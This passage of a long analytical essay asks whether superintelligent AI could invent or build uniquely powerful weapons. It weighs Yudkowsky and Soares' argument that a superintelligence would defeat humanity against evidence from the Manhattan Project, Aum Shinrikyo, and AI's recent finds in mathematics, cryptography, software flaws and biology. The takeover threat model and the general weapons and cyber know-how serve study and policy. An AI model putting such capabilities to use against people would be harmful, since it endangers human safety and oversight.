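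Pizarro's guns were new to the Incas, but Europeans had used firearms for generations, and ordinary human ingenuity had produced everything his soldiers carried. The example shows how helpless a society can be against weapons from one that is centuries ahead. This supports the weak claim, since a machine that compressed centuries of research into a few years might put its owner in Pizarro's position. It is not evidence for weapons that people could never have invented.

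Yudkowsky and Soares use a second comparison to argue that it hardly matters how a superintelligence would win. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains it, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat a human player without knowing which moves it will make. Yudkowsky and Soares are similarly confident that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, whatever strategy or strange technology it used.

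The chess prediction is safe because Stockfish has a long record of winning and because chess can be played much better than humans play it. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Before predicting a win from intelligence alone, we need to know how much room the game leaves for better play. War is certainly more like chess than noughts and crosses, but it is hard to say how much more. The existence premise is about how much room there is for more powerful weapons.

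The definition of intelligence can hide this gap. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which merges understanding with acting. A mind that can steer the world wherever it likes will, by definition, find some means of doing so, but whether nature provides the means should be a separate question.

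### How much room physics leaves

The laws of physics would constrain a superintelligence as much as they constrain us. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum essay, says it would probably not overturn the laws we already know, so its inventions might look familiar even if they were better than ours.

Known physics sets clearer limits on explosive power than on other features of weapons. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Turning a kilogram of matter entirely into energy, the most that physics allows, would release only about 1,100 times more than splitting the uranium. This would require antimatter, which has no convenient natural source, and making it would take at least as much energy as it later released. Governments have also shown little interest in bombs bigger than those of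 the 1960s. A future weapon that surpassed the hydrogen bomb would more likely do so by copying itself, being cheap or avoiding defences than by exploding with more force.

Accepted laws of physics have turned out to be incomplete before. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, a short explainer, gives the example of Newton's theory of gravity, which had extensive support before physicists found conditions in which it failed. But Einstein's correction barely changed Newton's predictions for everyday objects. Nuclear energy is a better example of a surprise, because in 1890 nobody suspected that certain ordinary rocks contained it. Another surprise of that kind is less likely now, because physicists have studied particle collisions with tens of thousands of times the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits.

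People can know the laws of physics without knowing everything that could be built with them. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. Living things and computer programs also obey known laws, but their parts can combine in far more ways than the parts of a bomb, so surprises are more likely in biology and computing than in physics.

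Past surprises do not prove that more remain. For centuries European explorers kept finding lands that were new to them, but eventually there were no more continents to find. Lists of inventions that succeeded after being called impossible also leave out the ones that failed. In 1935 British officials asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether a radio "death ray" could disable enemy aircraft. His assistant calculated that it could not, but that radio waves might detect aircraft, and this led to the use of radar for defence.

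The biggest problem is that no experiment could rule out an unspecified weapon. If critics show that one design would fail, others remain. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a thousand failed approaches do not matter if one succeeds, which is a fair reply to anyone who calls a technology impossible. But it also means that failures can never count for much against their claim. For example, nobody has introduced a more destructive kind of bomb since the hydrogen bomb of 1952, but this may be because bombs are close to a physical limit or because governments already had all the destructive power they wanted. Claims about particular kinds of weapon, such as how much skill it takes to engineer a dangerous virus, are easier to test and so more useful to a government deciding what to prepare for.

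Yudkowsky and Soares say that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to their book, because they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology existed. In another supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they add that human groups have repeatedly exploited fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. Their conclusion therefore depends less on the existence premise, but this does not support Matheny's conclusion, because a machine that won through better planning and ordinary weapons would not have needed a uniquely powerful one.

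## Whether ingenuity is what limits new weapons

Even if nature permits a weapon far more powerful than any we know, smarter minds would bring it closer only if a shortage of ideas keeps people from having it. If the obstacles are materials, money or laboratory practice, a genius would run into them too. The invention and construction premises both depend on ingenuity being the limit, and the best evidence on this comes from weapons people have already built or tried to build.

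### The Manhattan Project

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent $1.89 billion on the atomic bomb, a total that Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down by site. The spending suggests that the bomb depended on more than the brilliant physicists people often credit for it, who worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it.

| Where the money went | Millions of dollars at the time | Share |
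|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% |

About 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on producing materials, and less than 8 per cent on design and research. The workforce was similarly skewed. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a peak of 125,310 employees in 1944, of whom at most a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos and related sites. Because turnover was high, its estimate for the whole war is about half a million workers, or one American in 250.

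The scientists at Los Alamos could not make up for missing material with ingenuity. The Hiroshima bomb was ready by May 1945 except for its uranium, and Oak Ridge did not supply the last of that until July. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, similarly argues that Germany failed because it never came close to turning its physicists' understanding into an industrial programme, although that understanding was not too far behind. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

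These shares probably understate what ingenuity could have done, because the plants themselves took considerable invention, and the project would have needed fewer of them if its designers could have worked out beforehand which methods would work best. The project built heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, but graphite worked and little of the heavy water was used. Oak Ridge had three kinds of enrichment plant partly because nobody knew in advance which would work best.

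Better thinking might also have started the project sooner. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the nuclei without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but almost nobody took her seriously, and scientists did not recognise fission until the end of 1938. This is good support for the invention premise, but only for the weak claim, since people of ordinary ability did eventually recognise fission.

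### The Nth Country Experiment

Twenty years later, an American weapons laboratory tried to find out how hard the design was by itself. Officials in the early 1960s worried about which country would get the bomb next, which they called the "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design a bomb from unclassified sources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

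The National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of the experiment, describes how it worked. In 1964 Livermore chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to avoid all classified information, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away. They were to design a weapon that, in small numbers, would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

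They finished after about three person-years of work. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. A problem that had occupied some of the world's best physicists during the war was now within reach of two or three good ones. The work still took ability, and James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the ones who did were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

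The three had two advantages over the scientists at wartime Los Alamos. They could read twenty more years of published physics, and they knew that a bomb was possible. Someone inventing a truly new weapon wouldn't know whether it could work and might spend years on something impossible, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to copy a weapon than of how hard it is to invent one.

Their bomb was also only a design. The laboratory's report estimated that plants to make the fissile material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive still considers getting this material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

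Frank thought even stolen blueprints would convey less than the public imagined, because understanding is much harder to transfer than basic facts. Sociologists call the missing understanding tacit knowledge, meaning skill people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. The need for testing was another limit. The physicists judged their design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A weapon more advanced than the hydrogen bomb would presumably need testing at least as much.

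### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make chemical and biological weapons in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It recruited people with scientific training, and one of the men who attacked the Tokyo subway had graduated top of his year in applied physics at Waseda University. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) credits the cult with impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Even so, the cult never produced a biological weapon capable of mass casualties.

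The cult did better with chemistry, but still fell short of its aims. Its sarin, a nerve agent, killed 13 people on the subway in March 1995 and injured thousands. An earlier attack was meant to kill several judges. According to Fox News, they survived, but eight people in a nearby apartment building died when the wind changed.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison, to find out what had gone wrong, according to CNAS (2011), the Washington think tank that published the study. The cult's work was often clumsy, and one member fell into a fermentation tank and nearly drowned. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can more often follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Rosenau puts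 some of the blame on the organisation, because a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group is a bad place for scientific judgement.

The cult was trying to make weapons that governments had made decades earlier, so someone who could invent new weapons would not have helped. An adviser who could spot mistakes might have, and spotting mistakes takes intelligence. Better thinking can therefore lower the barrier of tacit knowledge to some extent, but it is uncertain how much of a skilled experimenter's ability anyone could pass on in words and pictures to someone who has never done the work.

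Danzig and colleagues found little reassurance in the cult's failures. The cult kept trying until something worked, which Danzig compared to Russian roulette, where most chambers are empty. Trial and error took time and exposed the cult to accidents and the authorities' attention. Good advice could shorten that time and would leave fewer failures for the police to notice.

### A calculation

The disagreement about ingenuity is partly about how much of a weapon's development time goes on thinking, and how much better designs would shorten the rest. Suppose that a new weapon takes 100 months to develop, with 30 spent on thinking and 70 on building and testing. A mind that did all the thinking instantly would finish in 70 months, only 1.43 times as fast (100 ÷ 70). If its designs also halved the time needed for building and testing, it would finish in 35 months, or 2.86 times as fast.

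More generally, let t be the share of the project that consists of thinking, and let b be the fraction of the building and testing that remains once the thinking is better. With instant thinking,

speed-up = 1 / (b × (1 − t)).

| Share of the project spent thinking | Building and testing unchanged (b = 1) | Halved (b = 0.5) | Cut to a tenth (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.05 times | 2.1 times | 10.5 times |
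| 30 per cent | 1.43 times | 2.86 times | 14.3 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |

Even unlimited intelligence cannot get past the figures in the first column unless it reduces b. Sceptics mostly assume b will stay near 1, while enthusiasts expect it to fall far.

The history of fission gives a rough idea of t. About eleven years passed between Fermi's experiment and the first atomic test, and for the first four and a half nobody understood what he had done. Perfect insight in 1934 would have shortened the wait to about six and a half years, a speed-up of 1.7 times. Instant design work at Los Alamos might have saved little more, because the designers worked while the plants were being built. Choosing the right plants at the start would have reduced b, but we don't know by how much.

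The calculation treats thinking and testing as separate activities, but in practice each feeds the other. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) formalizes this point. It distinguishes intelligence, roughly the efficiency of reasoning, from knowledge, since a person can be intelligent but uneducated. It treats experimental testing as the bottleneck and derives a mathematical limit on how much intelligence can speed up progress.

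### Thoughts without results

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He criticized it in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells grow at their own pace. An intelligence that never experiments or builds prototypes, he writes, "can have thoughts but not results". In a later Technium essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that the most persistent researchers sometimes beat the cleverest. Aum Shinrikyo also got its sarin through persistence.

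Kelly was responding to a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, which moves quickly from protein folding to nanotechnology. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says this in some ways matched work that would have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. That saving in laboratory work counts against Kelly, but AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent about fifty years measuring, which supports his view. Where nobody has collected such data, a machine would have to start by collecting it.

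Edward Geist, a nuclear security researcher, makes a similar objection in Transcend's *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity* (2015). He thinks even machines smarter than humans could never escape "the tedium of an iterative research and development process". His suggestion that AI had shown little sign of intelligence was wrong, or is at least out of date, but this objection doesn't depend on how clever the machine is.

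Kelly's argument is strongest against the idea that everything would happen in a week. He accepts that a very capable AI would speed up science, and hopes it would do so significantly. But his advice to relax doesn't follow for weapons, because a dangerous weapon that arrives ten years early could still catch governments unprepared.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly that intelligence is different from power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also attribute human abilities more to our mastery of tools than to our biology. Weapons development fits this view well. The physicists of 1945 had much the same brains as those of 1745, but they had reactors, precision instruments and two more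 centuries of results. A brilliant machine without a laboratory would have those results but would lack the equipment. Benjamin Kuipers's warning about "super-power" also relies on the distinction between intelligence and power.

Most of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss concern the spread of technology through an economy. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks. But a weapon needs only one determined programme, not adoption across an economy, and governments can move fast when the need is urgent. The Manhattan Project went from little more than paper plans to its peak workforce in 22 months. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that the limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, so they are partly recommending these limits as well as predicting them.

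It is unclear whether falling research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues documented, strengthens the sceptics' case about weapons. If good ideas take more thought to find than they used to, thinking makes up a larger share of each project, and faster thinking saves more time. But if researchers need larger experiments to find the next idea, as in particle physics, thinking makes up a smaller share.

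### How thinking could shorten the testing

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used an idea from economics to ask how much more a field would achieve with a little more intelligence if everything else stayed the same. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence". Like Kelly, he accepts that experiments take time and data may be missing. But he expects AI to get round many of these limits over the years, for example by inventing better instruments. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, a speed-up of about ten times. That is far more than 1.43 times, though the progress would still take years.

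One of his examples is CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but it took them about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. As with fission, someone could have had the idea much earlier. There may be many more such ideas, but we can't estimate how many from these two examples, because people tend to remember only the overlooked clues that led somewhere.

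MacAskill and Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think a century of technological progress in less than a decade is more likely than not, even after allowing for the time experiments take. To account for this and for scarce equipment, they multiply the growth in research effort that their simple model requires by ten, to about 10,000-fold. Their conservative projection has AI research effort growing about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which is about a thousand times the growth required.

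The extra factor of ten assumes that more thinking can make up for missing experiments, which the sceptics deny. Thinking already took no time in the 100-month project, so ten times as much of it would save no time unless it also reduced the testing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that the slowest fields do not hold back overall progress, because mathematics, computer science and other fast fields raise the average. That is true, but a higher average is little help to a government that wants one particular weapon if that weapon depends on a slow field.

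A thought experiment in the same paper shows how much construction a uniform speed-up would require. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Manhattan Project would have had to reach its peak workforce in less than ten weeks and build two industrial complexes on a similar schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be uneven, faster where reasoning and simulation are enough and slower where experiments are expensive.

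Their better argument is that abundant thinking would change how experiments are done. If equipment were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to planning how to use it. AI could also reanalyse old data and run many experiments side by side. How much this helps depends on whether each experiment needs the results of earlier ones. A laboratory with enough equipment could finish 1,000 independent week-long tests in a week. If each test depended on the previous result, they would take about 19 years, and only a cleverer choice of tests could shorten that.

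Simulation is the most direct way to avoid testing, and the early AI program EURISKO showed how powerful it can be. Its creator, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used the program in 1981 to design a fleet for a science-fiction wargame tournament. Geist recounts that experienced players laughed at the odd collection of ships, which then beat them all. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a completely different strategy. Most of EURISKO's original ideas were stupid, and it could find the good ones only by fighting huge numbers of simulated battles. Lenat had also weeded out bad ideas by hand, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit.

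This is a small example of a machine inventing weapons that people had not thought of, and it worked because the rulebook described the game's world completely. Nobody has a complete description of the real world. *Trust and Cooperation* gives an example from astronomy. A model that treats the Earth and the Moon as single points can predict their orbits but not the shadow of an eclipse, because it leaves out their size. Often only a test reveals that such an omission matters, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb learned when its explosion was unexpectedly large.

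The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992 and relies partly on simulations to maintain its arsenal. But it can check them against more than a thousand earlier tests. The simulations are most trustworthy for weapons that resemble those already tested, and a uniquely powerful weapon would by definition be different.

In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, stopping only to recharge. Robots like this could remove much of the need for skilled manual work, at least in procedures that engineers have already set up, but they cannot make chemical reactions run faster or cells grow faster.

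In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect AI to direct human workers at first and use robots later. Eventually, robots might build factories that make more robots, and industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. The construction premise would then become easier to satisfy, but only after a fairly gradual start. A country with a thousand times today's industry could also make far more nuclear warheads without any new ideas, the kind of build-up Gubrud feared.

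### Which weapons need little building

Malicious software fits the argument best. The design is the finished product, copies cost almost nothing, and an attacker can often test an attack in minutes on a copy of the target's software. Thinking may well make up 90 per cent of such a project, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. AI has already found new attacks, as the next section describes. However, software can damage only what computers control, and defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses.

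A new plan for using existing weapons also requires building little. A machine might find a better way to hunt submarines with the sensors a navy already has, or a weakness in how a country guards its missiles. Exercises and wargames could test part of the plan, but the enemy's reaction would remain uncertain until the attack.

It is less clear whether ingenuity is what limits engineered pathogens. Joy treated them as weapons that knowledge alone makes possible, but Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests that it was not enough in the 1990s. By a rule of thumb from Danzig and colleagues, quoted by Fox News, makers of ordinary bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Biologists need months more because the work takes skill and slow experiments than because it takes buildings. The rule of thumb predates automated laboratories and expert AI advice, which could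 reduce the skill needed.

Swarms of small drones need much more manufacturing than their size suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, or about eight billion drones, would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. The world's factories make roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and at that rate they would take more than six years to make the drones. A smaller swarm could still kill a great many people, but its makers would need parts and assembly lines more than they would need a superhuman inventor.

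Most of the weapons that could upset nuclear deterrence would require large-scale construction. A missile shield would need interceptors, radars and probably satellites, and a network for tracking submarines would need sensors across whole oceans. A machine might design either system quickly, but the owner would still spend years building it while rivals watched.

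## What AI has already discovered

Discoveries in mathematics and software require little or no physical construction, so if machines have surpassed ordinary human ingenuity, the evidence should appear there first. To judge what a discovery means for the argument about weapons, it helps to ask whether it was new, whether people would soon have made it without AI, whether it required physical work, and whether it helped defenders as much as attackers.

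### Proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread out. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they get rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how far that estimate can stray from the true count. Mathematicians failed to prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

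Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. That is probably more Lean than people had written in total until then. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who use and extend the language, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checking programs had accepted it.

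The result was new and nobody seems to have been close to it, which makes it the best evidence so far for the strong claim, that machines can find what people never would. But mathematicians took 358 years to prove Fermat's last theorem and did it without AI, so 167 years of failure doesn't show that people would never have proved this one. Alpöge also steered Claude's work, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), beginning in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

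Three months earlier, Claude had tried the problem and failed, but it improved a long-standing result on a related question (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). In September an OpenAI model solved another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down.

OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication is more surprising in one respect, because many experts had expected a different answer. A matrix here is a square grid of numbers, and the school method of multiplying two grids with n rows takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. Decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*), and many researchers thought the true value was 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published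 an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and in November it published another that no lower exponent is possible.

*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the October result for specialists. Human mathematicians found their own proofs of it within weeks, after fifty years in which nobody had, presumably because they now knew which answer to aim for. The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had the same kind of advantage.

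The practical gain is small. For grids with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion, n^2.371 (the best human method) is about three billion and n^2.25 is one billion. The threefold saving is theoretical, because these figures leave out a constant multiplier that may be enormous. Maier expects no effect on practical computing.

AI has contributed fewer ideas to the search for unusual elliptic curves. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's "rank" measures how many independent starting points are needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. People found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006 and one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that the human search took years, while Claude beat the record in days. Searchers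 have since examined roughly 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32.

All these records rely on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies devised in 2006, as Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* explained on 19 November 2026. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Two of the searchers told the magazine that answering this would probably take a new idea, and that no person or machine seemed to have one. Alpöge released the Riemann proof the day after the column appeared, so a lack of ideas about one problem is evidently weak evidence about another.

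Many other results fit the weak claim better. In 2025, mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have got any one of the results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would take one person about six years, and nobody is an expert in all those areas.

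None of these proofs has an obvious military use. Contrary to popular belief, proving the Riemann hypothesis would not in itself break encryption, because a code-breaker could always have assumed it was true and tried any method that depended on it.

### Codes

Armies have long cared about cryptography, a branch of mathematics. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious flaw. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would divide the work by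 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computation. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that people mostly managed the project and checked the calculations, and did not supply cryptographic expertise. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

People might well have found the weakness themselves within a few years. They had broken several earlier candidates during review, including SIKE, which two mathematicians in Belgium broke in 2022 in about an hour on a laptop, five years after its designers had submitted it. Two years of review is not long by comparison. But the designers and reviewers were among the world's best specialists, and a small company could afford a budget of $100,000.

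The attack clearly helped defenders more. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes that HAWK was still experimental, so nobody depended on it. When it was withdrawn, the designers lost their work, but no secrets were exposed. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Mythos Preview also sped up attacks on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by 200 to 800 times. The full cipher scrambles data more thoroughly and remains safe. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the two results as very different in quality.

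The discoveries that became public in December were more serious because they concerned codes in use. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to "post-quantum" codes, which rely on different mathematics. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two families of codes that protect much of the web.

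The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. On 5 December the two companies published a joint statement that announced no pause. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They defended continuing the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

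Two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives Goldwasser's argument some support, since a third with similar models could probably do the same. It is less clear whether the discoveries were new, because code-breaking agencies keep their best results secret. IBM and the NSA, for example, knew of one powerful technique about fifteen years before academics published it around 1990. Someone may already have known about these weaknesses and used them.

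Defenders were lucky that a replacement was ready when AI created a new reason to need one. The US standards body NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 out of concern about quantum computers. Switching to them is slow, however. Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to convert their own systems by the middle of 2027, and most hospitals and small firms will surely take longer. This resembles the earlier case in which research produces a weapon sooner but the defence has to wait for factories.

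New codes also cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied, and the attacker could read those messages if the attack ever becomes practical. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve. But *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) interprets the joint statement as a strong sign that encryption will not suddenly collapse.

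### Flaws in software

Most attackers can get in through a programming mistake, so they never break encryption. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview and showed that the model could find and exploit such mistakes by itself in a very wide range of software. One of the mistakes it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The individual flaws are new but mostly of known kinds. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and said an elite human researcher could have discovered every one it had seen. This is a clear case of the weak claim, because elite researchers are scarce and had not found those 271 flaws.

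AI can also repair the software flaws it finds. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest that ended in August 2025, in which automated systems searched real programs for planted flaws. Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave early access to companies that maintain important software, so defenders had a head start. How much this helps depends on how quickly users install fixes. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Some industrial equipment runs for decades without an update, so its owners may not benefit from a fix even after the manufacturer releases it.

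These skills have direct military value, and RAND's examples of a wonder weapon include a system that is extremely good at finding flaws. But a cyberattack meant to damage machinery may also require physical testing. The Stuxnet program damaged about a thousand centrifuges in Iran's uranium plant around 2010, and The New York Times reported that Israel had first tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Without such equipment, an attacker would have had to guess how the real machines would behave.

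### Designs for living things

Biology lies between software and heavy engineering, because a computer can produce a design, but it has to be tested in a laboratory. In a search for new antibiotics published in *Cell* in 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues measured how about 2,300 molecules affected bacteria, trained a model on the results and used it to rank more than 100 million others. They tested 23 of the most promising, and eight killed bacteria or stopped them growing. People could not have examined 100 million molecules by hand, but the model depended on the laboratory measurements used to train it.

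AI has since moved from choosing molecules to designing them. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins. In 2025, he and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that their new proteins protected mice from lethal doses of snake toxins. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

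Sixteen successes from 300 designs is an impressive rate for whole genomes, and a modest laboratory can test that many. But the designs were variations on an existing virus, which the AI had as a model. Making a virus that reproduces in a dish is also much easier than predicting how a disease would spread through a population, and no small laboratory could safely test such a prediction.

The same skills can serve an attacker. In 2022 researchers at a drug company reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had reversed their software's usual aim of avoiding toxicity. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The researchers made none of them, so the predictions remain untested. A longer list of poisons may not matter much, because known nerve agents are already deadly in tiny amounts, and Aum Shinrikyo's obstacle was producing and spreading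 one.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous sequences. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, researchers led by Microsoft reported that some of this software missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They warned the suppliers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The discovery helped defenders more than attackers because the researchers who found the gap wanted to close it. The updated software still misses about 3 per cent of those designs, and any supplier that does not screen its orders would miss them all.

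### Why this does not settle the matter for physical weapons

| Discovery | New? | Would people have found it soon? | Physical work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Probably not | None | Neither side |
| Exponent of 9/4 | Yes | Probably not | None | Neither side |
| High-rank curves | New examples, old technique | Probably, with enough computers | None | Neither side |
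| Attack on HAWK | Yes | Perhaps within a few years | None | Defenders |
| Weaknesses in current codes | New to the public | Unknown | None to find, a great deal of replacement to fix | Attackers for stored messages, defenders for future ones |
| Software flaws | Mostly new cases of known kinds | Singly, but not in such numbers | Little, unless the target is a machine | Whoever acts first |
| Biological designs | Often | Some of them | Laboratory tests of every design | Mostly medicine so far |

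AI's lead over people is clearest in the rows where no physical work is needed. This could be a coincidence, since developers have put a lot of effort into mathematics and programming, but there are reasons to expect it.

The first is the number of attempts. The search for elliptic curves went through about 10 billion billion candidates, while the virus designers tested about 300. A search can succeed even if almost every candidate fails, as long as a computer can check each one in a fraction of a second. If somebody has to build every candidate, a much larger share must work, and choosing them takes a kind of judgement that success in mathematics doesn't demonstrate.

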